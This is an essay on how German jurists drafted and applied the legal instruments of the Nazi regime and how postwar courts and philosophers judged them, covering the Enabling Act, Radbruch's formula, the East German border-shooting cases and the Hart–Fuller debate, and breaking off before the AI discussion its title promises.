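# How jurists who gave dictatorships legal form were judged afterwards, and what that implies for AI systems that draft or apply law

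## How jurists gave dictatorships a legal form

Jurists are people who work with law professionally, such as judges, prosecutors, ministry lawyers, drafters of statutes and law professors. Dictatorships need them because a modern state usually directs its officials, police and courts through statutes and decrees, which somebody must write, explain and apply. When a dictatorship falls, its jurists tend to defend themselves by saying that they only wrote or applied valid law. Courts and philosophers have argued over that defence since 1945, mostly about Germany and later about Chile, where a commission of lawyers prepared a constitution for a military government. The argument now also bears on AI systems that draft or apply law.

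Germany in 1933 is the usual starting point, because the Nazi Party took apart a democratic constitution largely by using the constitution's own procedures.

### The legal instruments of 1933

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which Germany's first republic adopted in 1919, gave the president emergency powers. When public security was seriously disturbed, he could take the measures needed to restore order, use the army if necessary, and suspend civil liberties (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Article 48*). Presidents came to use the clause as a substitute for the Reichstag, the national parliament. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and only 5 in 1932, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932 (Schneider, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, 1953). Germans were thus used to rule by decree when President Paul von Hindenburg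 made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

On 27 February a young Dutch militant, Marinus van der Lubbe, set fire to the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48, presented as a defence against Communist violence (English text in *German History in Documents and Images*). The decree suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", which allowed arrests, censorship, bans on meetings and associations, phone tapping, house searches and confiscations beyond the ordinary legal limits. It also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order, and it replaced life imprisonment with death as the penalty for crimes such as high treason and arson. The government never withdrew or narrowed the decree.

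The Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 went much further. An enabling act transfers some of parliament's lawmaking power to the government, and there was nothing new in that. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2014), in *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD*, the research service of today's German parliament, counted twelve such acts from 1914 to 1933. Officials in the interior ministry began from a model of December 1923, and on 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, a lawyer by training, was still proposing a power to take "measures". Five days later the cabinet approved a draft under which it could make full statutes, including statutes that departed from the constitution. The five articles, in the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*, came to this:

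- Article 1 allowed the cabinet to enact national laws alongside the Reichstag, including the budget and government borrowing. The finance expert Johannes Popitz had asked for that addition in cabinet.
- Article 2 allowed these laws to deviate from the constitution, provided that they left alone the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber of the German states, as well as the powers of the president.
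- Article 3 had the chancellor issue the laws instead of the president, and switched off the constitution's ordinary rules of legislation.
- Article 4 removed parliament's consent to treaties with foreign states.
- Article 5 ended the act on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet replaced the present one.

On paper, the reservations in Articles 2 and 5 were real limits. Schneider traced what happened to each. The Nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, but lawyers agreed that it was still the "present" cabinet as long as Hitler was chancellor. The regime abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. When Hindenburg died that August, a cabinet law merged his office with Hitler's. The Reichstag, now filled with Hitler's followers, extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The cabinet issued 218 laws in 1933 alone, while the Reichstag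 passed only seven more during the entire regime.

One of the 218 was the law of 14 July 1933 against the founding of new parties. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law against the Founding of New Parties* gives the full text, which has two articles. The first makes the National Socialist German Workers' Party the only political party in Germany. The second sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for anyone who maintains another party or founds a new one. Hitler, Frick and the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, signed the law without a Reichstag vote. The Reichstag remained as an institution, as Article 2 of the Enabling Act required, but with nobody left in it to oppose the government.

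### Whether the Enabling Act was validly passed

The act changed the constitution, so under Article 76 two thirds of the Reichstag's members had to be present and two thirds of those present had to vote for it. Hitler's coalition held 340 of the 647 seats after the election of 5 March. On 23 March none of the 81 Communists and only 94 of the 120 Social Democrats could take part. Some of the absent deputies were in detention and others had gone into hiding. Members of the SA and SS, the Nazi paramilitaries, stood in the chamber, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

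Hermann Göring, who presided, announced that the house had 566 members, leaving out the Communists. The vote on the Enabling Act met the requirements even on Schneider's corrected count of 647 members. The quorum was then 432, and 538 deputies voted. The 444 votes in favour were well above the required two thirds of those voting, which was 359. Sources differ on when the Communists lost their seats. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste date the annulment to three days after the election, whereas Schneider found no legal basis for it before a cabinet law of 31 March, which itself rested on the Enabling Act. The cabinet minutes favour Schneider's account, since on 15 March Frick was still advising his colleagues not to cancel the seats.

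The vote count does not settle the matter, however, because shortly before the vote the Reichstag had changed its own rules so that deputies absent without excuse counted as present. Frick had wanted this in case the opposition boycotted the session. Enough deputies came that the rule did not affect the result, but Schneider thought the change plainly unconstitutional, and wrote that the Reichstag abandoned the Weimar constitution then, not only when it passed the act.

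Coercion is harder to dismiss. Schneider argued that the deputies could still decide freely, because the Social Democrats voted no despite facing at least as much pressure as anyone. That inference seems weak to me. The courage of 94 deputies shows that it was possible to vote no, but not how the rest would have voted without that pressure.

The middle-party deputies whose votes passed the Enabling Act knew what their vote meant, according to Morsey's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1992). The Catholic Centre Party, whose 73 seats mattered most, relied on assurances from Hitler. Its former chancellor Heinrich Brüning later recalled that Hitler and Frick had promised a letter restoring civil liberties, and had then assured the party's leader, Ludwig Kaas, that it was already at the Kroll Opera, where the Reichstag was meeting. The letter had not arrived. Schneider held that such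 deceit may excuse the deputies in historical judgment but cannot undo their votes.

Schneider's own new objection concerned the Reichsrat, which also had to approve the act by two thirds, so 23 votes could have blocked it. Reich commissioners, who were agents of the national government, controlled the 13 votes of the Prussian government and the 7 of Saxony. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in October 1932 that such commissioners could not represent a state in the Reichsrat, because the chamber existed to give the states a voice independent of the national government. That left 20 votes open to challenge, three fewer than were needed to block the act, and Schneider lacked the records to check the other states. The objection is strong because it relies on a ruling that already stood in 1933.

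Whether the content of the act was lawful depended on whether any majority could vote the constitution away. Carl Schmitt, a leading constitutional theorist, had argued in 1928 that none could. In his view, the amending power covered single provisions, as long as the identity of the constitution as a whole survived. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary on the constitution, dismissed this as a political wish with no basis in the text. He held that a two-thirds majority could change anything, including the republic and democracy. Richard Thoma and most lawyers of the time agreed with Anschütz, and by their standard the content of the act was lawful. West Germany's constitution of 1949 adopted a limit of the kind Schmitt had proposed.

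Postwar courts took three positions on the Enabling Act of 23 March 1933. In January 1947 the high court of the French occupation zone held that the exclusion of 81 elected deputies had made the Reichstag's composition unlawful. A few months later a court of appeal in Tübingen accepted this, and explained why twelve years of legislation remained in force by treating the cabinet's laws as customary law. West Germany's Federal Court of Justice left the question open in 1952 and reasoned that a successful revolution creates new, formally valid law. Schneider objected that an upheaval alone creates no law until the people concerned accept it, so he gave great weight to the Reichstag's vote and Hindenburg's signature. Under the reasoning of the Tübingen court and the Federal Court of Justice, the regime's statutes kept their force as law even if the Act had been passed unlawfully, which left the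 jurists' defence intact.

### What jurists did, and why blame may differ

Drafters can hardly plead that a statute bound them, since it was not yet law when they wrote it. They can plead that a minister chose its aim and that others applied it. Frick was both a minister and a lawyer. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which sentenced him to death in 1946, counted against him the anti-Jewish laws he had drafted and signed.

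Administrators turned the text into circulars, guidelines and decisions on individual files. They had to follow their superiors' instructions, but they often had room to read a rule narrowly or broadly, and their reading applied in every office below them. Prosecutors also took instructions, from the justice ministry, but they picked out particular people, chose the charges and proposed the sentences.

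The Weimar constitution made judges independent and subject only to the law, so a judge could not easily claim that a superior had ordered his verdict, but he had a better claim than anyone else that the statute had required it. He also had the accused in front of him and knew what the sentence would do. Most German judges accepted the new government as legitimate, and the highest court did nothing to challenge the Enabling Act. The former civil servant Arnold Brecht, whom Schneider quotes with approval, thought that judges and officials would probably have fought an open coup, but that after Hitler's appointment and the Reichstag's vote they saw no choice but to obey in their official capacity.

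Law professors had no power over anyone, so any harm their writings did came through other people's decisions, and criminal courts can rarely hold them liable for it. But they were freer than other jurists to keep silent, and they told the rest of the profession that what it was doing was law. Schneider conceded that legal scholars had helped explain away the limits in the Enabling Act, and attributed this to lawyers being swept along by events and eager to find order in them.

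Schmitt is the best-known example. He had taught that no amendment could destroy the constitution, but in 1933 he welcomed the Enabling Act as a provisional constitution for the new state and joined the Nazi Party. In 1934 he published an article that defended Hitler's killing of political rivals without trial. After the war, American authorities held him for more than a year, and prosecutors questioned him at Nuremberg in 1947 but did not charge him. He lost his professorship, refused to go through denazification and never taught at a university again, but he kept publishing almost until his death in 1985.

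Hans Globke, an official in the interior ministry, published a commentary on the Nuremberg Laws in 1936 with his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart. The laws had stripped Jews of citizenship and forbidden them to marry non-Jews. After the war Globke said that he had stayed in office to soften the rules. From 1953 to 1963 he ran the chancellery of West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. East German lawyers accused him of having also drafted Prussia's own enabling act in 1933, and in July 1963 East Germany's supreme court sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment. The trial served East German propaganda. West Germany ignored the verdict, and none of its courts convicted him.

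### Whether "it was the law" is an excuse

Legal positivism and natural law recur in the arguments about such careers. Legal positivism is the view that whether a rule is law depends on its source, such as a vote in parliament, and not on its moral merit. Anschütz reasoned this way about the amending power. A positivist can still think a law wicked and urge people to break it. Natural law is the view that some moral standards bind lawmakers too, so a statute that violates them may not be law at all.

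Retroactive punishment is punishment under a law made after the act. Most legal systems forbid it, since people can only follow rules that exist when they act. A crime against humanity is an atrocity against civilians, such as murder, enslavement, deportation or persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. The Allies' Control Council Law No. 10 of 1945 punished such acts whether or not they had been legal in the country where they were committed.

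Suppose a judge condemned a man to death in 1942 under a decree the regime had properly issued, and a court tries him for it a few years later. He answers that the decree was law. The court can accept this defence and acquit him. It can apply a newer or higher law, as the Allies did, but then it must answer the charge of retroactive punishment. It can hold that the decree was never law, which Gustav Radbruch's 1946 formula permits in cases of extreme injustice. Or it can treat the decree as valid and ask whether the judge applied it honestly.

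## Radbruch's formula: extreme injustice is not law

A judge who pleads that he only applied valid law assumes that whatever the regime enacted was law. Gustav Radbruch rejected this assumption in a 1946 essay, published in English as *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (2006). He was a legal philosopher who had served as justice minister in the Weimar Republic and lost his chair at Heidelberg in 1933. His formula leaves most unjust statutes in force but treats the very worst as no law at all. German courts have relied on it ever since, and the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, its best-known modern defender, shortened it to "extreme injustice is not law".

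### The cases behind the essay

When Radbruch wrote, German courts and prosecutors were already setting Nazi law aside on whatever grounds they could find. In November 1945 a municipal court in Wiesbaden ruled that the statutes forfeiting Jewish property to the state conflicted with natural law and had been void from the start. Radbruch's other examples concerned criminal law, and he took most of them from newspaper reports.

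Puttfarken, a clerk in the justice department, reported a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that "Hitler is a mass murderer and to blame for the war". The appeal court in Kassel condemned Göttig to death for preparing high treason, and also held against him that he had listened to foreign radio. After the war, a Thuringian criminal court in Nordhausen tried Puttfarken for bringing about Göttig's execution.

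The prosecutor, Friedrich Kuschnitzki, began by arguing that no law, even under Hitler, had obliged Puttfarken to denounce Göttig. The criminal code did require people to report planned treason, but Göttig had written the truth, which Kuschnitzki considered the opposite of treason. Puttfarken more or less admitted that he had wanted to send Göttig to the gallows, and he must have known that nobody accused of such a remark in the third year of the war would survive. Kuschnitzki then offered three alternative grounds for conviction. The first was that Puttfarken had committed murder himself, using the Kassel court as his tool. If the court rejected that, it could find that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers and Puttfarken their accomplice. If it rejected that too, it could convict him under Control Council Law No. 10.

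The Nordhausen court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder. Radbruch, who was working from press reports of the time, says the court sentenced him to life imprisonment, but Vinx (2025), in *Radbruch's Legal Philosophy*, reports a death sentence. Because someone can be an accomplice to murder only if another person committed it, the verdict implied that the Kassel judges were murderers, although they were not on trial.

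In Saxony the chief public prosecutor, J. U. Schroeder, announced that he would prosecute judges for inhuman death sentences even where a Nazi statute supported them. He argued that everything enacted under the Enabling Act was invalid because the Act had lacked its two-thirds majority, and that human rights stand above all written law. He was wrong about the vote count, as Radbruch's colleague Walter Jellinek pointed out.

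A court in Halle sentenced two executioner's assistants, Kleine and Rose, to death, apparently under Control Council Law No. 10. Kleine had taken part in 931 executions between April 1944 and March 1945 and earned 26,433 marks from them. The newspaper report stressed that an assistant could quit at any time.

Schroeder also dealt with a Saxon soldier who had guarded prisoners of war on the eastern front and deserted in 1943, disgusted by their treatment. A sergeant found him at his wife's flat and tried to arrest him, and the soldier shot the sergeant in the back. When the soldier returned from Switzerland in 1945, the public prosecutor's office prepared to charge him with the killing. Schroeder ordered his release, relying on the criminal code's rule on necessity and adding that what the courts had called law in 1943 was no longer valid.

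Radbruch agreed with these prosecutors that a statute can be unlawful, but he rejected Kuschnitzki's remark that scruples about legal form only obscure the plain facts. He thought Germans needed legal form more than ever after twelve years without legal certainty.

### Three values and two clauses

Radbruch began by asking why anyone ought to obey a statute. Positivists, as he described them, held that a statute binds because it has enough power behind it, a view he summed up in the maxim "a law is a law". Radbruch replied that power can force people to comply but cannot oblige them to. He argued that the obligation has to come from a value the statute serves, and he named three such values.

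Legal certainty means that people can know the rule and rely on it. Radbruch held that any statute is better than none, because every statute creates some certainty whatever its content. The core of justice is treating equals equally. Purposiveness (*Zweckmäßigkeit*) means that law serves the public good. Radbruch ranked purposiveness last, rejecting the Nazi slogan that law is whatever benefits the people. He thought that in the long run people benefit only from law that creates certainty and aims at justice.

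He found it harder to rank certainty against justice, because justice itself requires certainty. It is unjust for courts to read a rule one way here and now and another way elsewhere tomorrow. When a bad but properly enacted statute collides with a just rule that nobody has enacted, there are reasons of justice on both sides. Radbruch therefore gave neither value a flat priority and wrote a default with exceptions:

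- By default, enacted law backed by power prevails, even when it is unjust and does the people no good.
- Under the intolerability clause, the default gives way when the conflict between statute and justice becomes so intolerable that the statute, as "flawed law", must yield.
- Under the disavowal clause, a statute is not even flawed law if the lawmaker made no attempt at justice and deliberately betrayed equality in issuing it. Such a statute lacks the nature of law altogether.

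The intolerability clause depends on how unjust a statute is, and Radbruch admitted that he could draw no sharp line there. The disavowal clause depends on what the lawmaker was trying to do, and here he claimed the line was perfectly clear. A statute can fall under one clause without the other. A government might sincerely try to be fair and still enact something monstrous, which would fall under the intolerability clause alone. It might also deliberately betray equality by writing a small privilege for party members into a pension law. By the letter of the disavowal clause, that privilege is not law at all, although few people would call it intolerable.

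Scholars disagree on whether Radbruch meant two separate tests. Alexy, who named the clauses, thinks he did. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus sees a single scale that runs from minor to major conflicts of value. Vinx sides with Alexy because of Radbruch's earlier books. Vinx argues that Radbruch's philosophy from 1914 on supported the view that wicked commands are not law. The 1946 essay only states the underlying definition, that law is an order meant to serve justice, and can look like dogma without the earlier work. Under that definition, a command that is not even meant to serve justice is not law.

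Radbruch applied the disavowal clause to the enactments by which the Nazi Party claimed the whole state for itself, a description that fits the 1933 law against new parties, and to every statute that treated human beings as subhuman. To show that the betrayal of equality was deliberate, he cited a case from August 1932, in which a court in Upper Silesia sentenced five storm troopers to death for murdering a Communist in the village of Potempa. Hitler sent the murderers a telegram of sympathy, and the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg wrote that people are not alike and so murders are not alike. Radbruch took this as an open declaration, before the party came to power, that its law would not treat equals equally.

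Few lawmakers announce their contempt for equality so plainly. A careful drafter can give a discriminatory statute a neutral title and a respectable preamble, and a court would then have to prove intent from minutes and drafts. The intolerability clause doesn't require proof of intent, which may be one reason later courts have mostly used it.

### Two statutes under the formula

The ordinance of December 1941 on criminal justice against Poles and Jews created a separate and far harsher criminal law for these two groups in the annexed eastern territories, under which even a hostile remark about Germans could be punished by death. The disavowal clause concerns what the lawmaker was attempting. The ordinance's title names the people it punishes, and the same act is treated differently depending on who committed it. Because the ordinance deliberately denies equality, it fails this clause regardless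 of how harsh its penalties are. It also fails the intolerability clause, because executing people for remarks is extremely unjust. If the ordinance is not law, a death sentence that relied on it has no statutory basis.

A harsh penalty for looting is a better test of the formula's limits. Suppose a wartime statute allows the death penalty for anyone who steals from bombed houses, but lets judges impose prison in lesser cases. It applies to everybody and protects people who have lost their homes, so the lawmaker has attempted justice. Death for theft is very severe, and many people would call it unjust. Under Radbruch's default, that is not enough to invalidate the statute, so a judge who applies it applies law.

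The answer changes if the statute prescribes death for every looter. Radbruch's examples of "statutory lawlessness" included provisions that threatened the same punishment, often death, for the slightest and the gravest offences alike, in order to intimidate. A mandatory death penalty for taking a tin of food from a ruin is of this kind, even if it applies to Germans and Poles equally. Germany adopted such a rule in September 1939, when a decree made death the penalty for looting in evacuated areas. A statute that applies to everyone can therefore still fail Radbruch's test, because treating very unequal cases alike also violates equality.

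In a third variant the statute is general and allows lesser penalties, but a judge imposes the death penalty only on foreign workers. Under the formula the statute remains valid, and the fault lies with the judge. Radbruch covered this case in his discussion of judges, where he held that a sentence within the judge's discretion can itself make a mockery of any intention of doing justice. A judge who imposes such a sentence has bent the law even if the statute is not wicked.

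### The restraints on the formula

Quotations of the formula usually stop after its two clauses. Radbruch immediately went on to warn that allowing anyone to deny that an enacted statute is law carries "frightful dangers for legal certainty".

Radbruch wanted statutes struck down by a higher court or by legislation, not by every judge on his own initiative. Legislation had already begun to do this. The Kontrollrat (1945), the Allied council that governed occupied Germany, repealed a list of Nazi laws and forbade courts and offices to apply any German enactment, of whatever date, in a way that favoured people for their ties to the Nazi Party or discriminated against others. In the American zone, Act No. 29 of May 1946 exempted political acts of resistance to Nazism from punishment. This resolved cases like the deserter's without a ruling on what had been law in 1943.

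The companion Act No. 22 punished Nazi crimes only if they had been criminal when committed. Radbruch accepted that restriction and judged the informer, the judges and the executioner's assistants under the German Criminal Code of 1871. He left Control Council Law No. 10 aside because German courts lacked primary jurisdiction under it. He used the formula to remove a defence, and the offence itself had to come from a code already in force.

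Radbruch held that a judge who passed a death sentence could be guilty of homicide only if he had also committed perversion of law, the offence of knowingly bending the law for or against a party. He reasoned that judges are independent so that they can submit to the law alone, and that a court may punish a judge for a decision only if he failed to submit to it. The objective element of perversion of law was met if the statute the judge applied was not law, or if his sentence mocked justice.

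The offence also required intention, and Radbruch questioned whether judges "deformed by the prevailing positivism", who knew no law except enacted law, could have intended to pervert the law by applying statutes. Even a judge who did intend it could plead necessity, since he would have risked his life by declaring Nazi law unlawful. Radbruch called this defence painful, because a judge ought to be ready to do justice even if it meant losing his life.

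These limits produced odd results in the cases Radbruch had started from. Puttfarken, the clerk who reported Göttig, could be guilty of murder while the judges who condemned Göttig might go free. Puttfarken was a murderer if he had wanted Göttig dead and had used the court to kill him. If he had only meant to pass on evidence, he could be an accomplice, but only if the judges were guilty of murder. Kleine and Rose had committed no crime by carrying out sentences as pronounced. Radbruch wrote that an executioner need not check whether a sentence is lawful and commits no offence by failing to resign.

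Vinx finds it awkward that Radbruch was severe towards informers but lenient towards judges. He thinks the claim that positivism had disarmed German lawyers is unconvincing as history and was partly a way of shielding those who had dutifully served the regime.

Radbruch also left a gap between the formula and its restraints. If an ordinary judge should leave invalidation to a higher court, it is hard to blame him for applying the 1941 ordinance, which no higher court in Germany would have struck down. Radbruch's rule on who may invalidate statutes concerned the legal clean-up after 1945. He offered the judge still sitting under a dictatorship only the ideal of justice at any price.

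### The formula in later courts

The West German courts took up the idea quickly. The highest court of the British zone, and after it the Federal Court of Justice, held that some Nazi provisions had never been law and that people who followed them remained punishable. They denied that this was retroactive because, they said, the offenders already knew the principles they had broken, which were indispensable to living together. The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed this history in a 1996 decision, which the European Court of Human Rights translated at length in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

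The Constitutional Court first used the formula in a case outside criminal law. Its leading decision, of February 1968, concerned the ordinance of 25 November 1941, which took German citizenship from Jews living abroad. The regime had previously stripped people of citizenship case by case, but the ordinance made the loss collective and automatic (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025). Magen, in *Naturalizations Obtained by Fraud*, treats the ordinance as the culmination of a practice that served to ostracise unwanted citizens and confiscate their property.

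The 1968 case concerned the estate of a Jewish lawyer who had emigrated to Amsterdam, was deported from there by the Germans in 1942, and did not survive. His citizenship at death determined which country's law governed the inheritance. West Germany's constitution let Nazi victims who had been stripped of their citizenship reclaim it, but he had died before he could apply. The court held that the ordinance revoking his citizenship contradicted justice so intolerably that it had been void from the beginning, so he had never lost his citizenship. The court took care not to force German citizenship on survivors who did not want it. The ruling did almost no harm to legal certainty, because it sent nobody to prison and nobody had a legitimate interest in relying on the ordinance.

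The border cases were harder because they ended in prison sentences. About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, and a private working group counted 938. On 1 December 1984 two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, who was 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall on a ladder. He bled to death before he reached a hospital two hours later. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

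In November 1992 the Federal Court of Justice upheld these two guards' convictions for manslaughter and their suspended sentences. East Germany's State Borders Act of 1982 allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime, and the East German authorities had read it as covering shots at unarmed fugitives. The court rejected this justification because it put the ban on crossing the border above the right to life. It cited Radbruch but did not equate the shootings with the Nazi mass murders. Because his criteria were too imprecise to apply easily, the court supplemented them with the international human rights covenants. In 1974 East Germany had ratified the United Nations covenant that protects the right to life and the freedom to leave one's country, so the judges could use a written standard that the state itself had accepted to decide when injustice had become intolerable.

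In 1993 the Berlin Regional Court sentenced the former defence minister, Heinz Kessler, to seven and a half years in prison and his deputy, Fritz Streletz, to five and a half. They appealed to the Constitutional Court together with a former border guard known as K.-H. W., and all three relied on the German constitution's ban on retroactive punishment.

The court rejected the appeals in October 1996. It accepted that this ban is absolute and that it also protects defences the law recognised at the time. But it reasoned that the ban's strictness rests on the special trust citizens may place in criminal laws made by a democratic parliament that has to respect basic rights. That trust has no basis where a state outlaws killing on paper but excuses and even encourages some killings, in grave breach of human rights. In that wholly exceptional situation, the court held, the ban no longer protects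 the defence. The court did not need higher law to establish the offence, because East Germany's own criminal code prohibited intentional killing.

The court found extreme injustice in the orders that told guards to "annihilate" border violators if they could not stop them otherwise. It did not condemn the text of the State Borders Act, and noted that the Act's wording on firearms corresponded to West Germany's own rules. Radbruch had written about wicked statutes, but by 1996 his formula was in use against a wicked practice under a fairly ordinary statute.

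Kessler and Streletz took the case to Strasbourg, as did Egon Krenz, East Germany's last Communist leader, whom the Berlin court had sentenced to six and a half years in 1997. RFE/RL reported that Krenz complained of "winner's justice". In March 2001 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of the European Convention's ban on retroactive punishment. The court noted that the German courts had taken different approaches to the defence and declined to choose between them. It asked instead whether East German law, as written, had made the acts criminal clearly enough for the applicants to foresee it.

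The European Court of Human Rights found that East German law had already made the shootings at the border a crime. Under the State Borders Act, shooting was the most extreme measure, and guards had to preserve life where possible. The constitution protected the person and liberty of every citizen. From 1968 on, the criminal code barred anyone who violated human rights from pleading a statute or an order in justification. The fugitives had been unarmed and had endangered nobody, so on the court's reading they had committed no serious crime and the Act did not permit the shots. The leaders could not appeal to the contrary practice, because they had created it themselves through secret orders. The court also held that a practice that emptied the written law of its substance was not "law" within the meaning of the Convention.

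The reading of the Act is strained at one point. The East German code listed an illegal crossing "committed jointly with others" among the serious cases, and in two of the shootings the judgment recounts, a pair of men had tried to cross together. The court stated that none of the cases was serious, without discussing the joint crossings. The argument about the leaders' own secret orders is much stronger, but it does not apply to people who only received the orders. In the case of the guard K.-H. W., decided alongside the leaders' case, the court also found no violation, and three of the seventeen judges dissented.

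### Vagueness and hidden retroactivity

The most common objection to the formula is that nobody can say where "intolerable" begins. Radbruch conceded this about the intolerability clause, and so did the Federal Court of Justice when it brought in the covenants. Alexy replies in *The Argument from Injustice*, first published in German in 1992, that the more extreme an injustice is, the more certain people can be that it is one. The formula applies only to extreme cases, so judges need not agree on where ordinary injustice begins, and little legal certainty is lost.

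The court decisions give this reply some support. The Berlin court, the Federal Court of Justice, the Constitutional Court and the Strasbourg court reasoned differently, but all rejected the leaders' defence. The formula's vagueness did no harm in judging the killing of unarmed people. It would matter more in less extreme cases, such as the mandatory death penalty for looting, which Radbruch's own examples suggest was not law but many wartime lawyers would have accepted as law.

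Alexy's reply also assumes a competent observer. An injustice that is certain to a judge in 1996 may not have been certain to a conscript who grew up behind the Wall, or to a judge who had absorbed the Nazi regime's view of Poles. In the case of K.-H. W., the Constitutional Court said that the injustice of a killing does not by itself prove that a soldier could recognise it, and that the trial court had to consider his upbringing and indoctrination. It upheld the conviction because it considered shooting down an unarmed fugitive so plainly unjustifiable that even an indoctrinated person could see it. The vagueness therefore also affects the question of guilt. Radbruch faced the same problem when he doubted that judges schooled in positivism could have intended to pervert the law.

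The other main objection is that the formula hides retroactive punishment. In 1942 every court in Germany would have treated the ordinance against Poles and Jews as law. On this view, a later court that declares it void from the beginning changes the legal position of a judge who applied it, while claiming that nothing has changed. H. L. A. Hart thought it more honest to pass an openly retroactive statute.

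Alexy answers that a court applying the formula states what the law already was rather than changing it, because extremely unjust rules never had legal force. This is consistent, but it persuades only people who already accept the formula. Someone who thinks a statute's validity depends only on its source will still see a man punished for doing what the law of his time allowed.

The Constitutional Court's 1996 argument is better because it does not depend on that dispute. The court openly acknowledged that its ruling restricted the ban on retroactive punishment. It reasoned that the ban protects trust in the law, and that a ruler's promise not to prosecute the killing of unarmed people does not deserve such trust. Whether the ban should protect only deserving people remains disputed. One can argue that it matters most when the accused is hateful and the public wants a conviction, but the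 court argued that a state which refuses to punish such killings because a dictatorship excused them would itself fall short of the rule of law.

The approach of 2001, which holds a dictatorship to its own written law, avoids the dispute only where the written law was better than the practice. East Germany had a constitution and a criminal code that the later judges could quote against its leaders. The purpose of the 1941 ordinances was explicit in their text, and a judge who followed them to the letter did what their drafters intended. To convict him, a later court needs Radbruch's formula or an openly retroactive rule such as Control Council Law No. 10, unless he bent even those ordinances against the accused.

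## Hart and Fuller: whether the wicked statutes were law

H. L. A. Hart, a legal positivist and professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, argued that a state which wanted to punish people for using Nazi law should pass an openly retroactive statute and admit what it was sacrificing. He made this argument in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), partly as a reply to Radbruch. Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, answered him in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Both men thought the Nazi statutes wicked, but they disagreed about whether the statutes had been law, and so about what the jurists who wrote and applied them had done wrong.

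### Hart's argument for open retroactivity

Their main example was a real case. In 1944 a German soldier spent a day at home on his way to a new posting. He told his wife what he thought of Hitler, and that it was a pity the assassination attempt of 20 July had failed. She had turned to other men while he was away and wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him to the local party leader, saying that a man who talked like that did not deserve to live. A court-martial sentenced him to death, but after a short imprisonment the authorities sent him back to the front. In 1949 the wife stood trial for unlawful deprivation of liberty, an offence under the Criminal Code of 1871, which had stayed in force throughout the Nazi period. She argued that her husband had broken the law and she had only reported a crime.

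Hart believed that the appeal court in Bamberg had found her guilty by declaring the Nazi statute void because it was immoral. He sympathised with the wish to punish her but objected to this method.

Hart defended the view of Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, the English founders of legal positivism, that a wicked law is still a law. Austin imagined a man condemned to death for a harmless act who protests that the statute violates the law of God. Austin wrote that the court will show him the weakness of his reasoning by hanging him. But Bentham and Austin also believed that people have a plain moral duty to resist laws that are wicked enough, which Hart thought Radbruch had overlooked. Denying that Nazi statutes were valid seems urgent only to someone who assumes that a valid law must be obeyed, and Hart thought this assumption was the real mistake. He replied that the slogan "law is law" may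 be true, but that it doesn't settle whether people should obey.

Hart saw three ways of dealing with the wife. The state could let her go, which he agreed might have been a bad thing. It could declare the old statute void. Or it could pass a new criminal law that applied to past acts, and so give up the ban on retroactive punishment, which he called "a very precious principle of morality". Hart thought that if the state did punish her, it should do so through a new law, but he did not claim that it had to punish her.

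Both methods of punishing her lead to prison, but Hart thought the choice between them mattered. A court that declares the statute void can treat the conviction as an ordinary application of existing law. Nobody then has to admit that the state sacrificed something valuable to convict her, and the public learns, falsely, that the things it values never conflict. He also thought that voiding the statute weakens moral protest. Anyone can understand the charge that a law is "too evil to be obeyed", but many people do not believe that an evil law is no law, and those who consider the idea must first work through a philosophical dispute.

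An open statute also has a practical advantage, because the legislature must specify which acts it covers and is accountable for the statute, whereas any judge with strong enough convictions can invoke a doctrine of invalidity.

Hart extended the argument from single statutes to whole legal systems. He accepted that general rules require officials to treat like cases alike, and that a system that protected nobody from violence would be pointless. But a system could meet both conditions and still apply "hideously oppressive" laws with perfect impartiality and leave slaves without any protection. He saw no reason to deny that such a society had law.

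### Fuller's reply

Fuller objected that Hart wrote as though Nazi law differed from English law only in its aims. He thought the Nazis had also damaged how the legal system worked, and that a lawyer could see this without appealing to any higher morality.

Fuller illustrated the point with an absolute monarch whose word is the only law and who cares only about his own advantage. The monarch threatens punishments and promises rewards but never checks who has obeyed, so he keeps punishing the loyal and rewarding the disobedient. When he corrects this, he becomes careless in his wording, and his subjects can't tell what he wants. Fuller concluded that even a selfish ruler has to accept some discipline before his commands amount to law, even bad law. He called this discipline the internal morality of law. It requires rules that people can know in advance, understand and follow, and officials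 who keep to them. A regime can partly meet these requirements, so Fuller wanted to ask how much of a legal system had survived under Hitler, instead of whether there had been one.

Fuller's most dramatic example was a statute of 3 July 1934. In the preceding days Hitler had ordered the killing of SA leader Ernst Röhm and many others without trial. Fuller, relying on *The New York Times*, counted more than seventy Nazis among the dead. The cabinet's statute declared these measures lawful without naming the people killed. Hitler later said that during those days he had been the supreme court of the German people.

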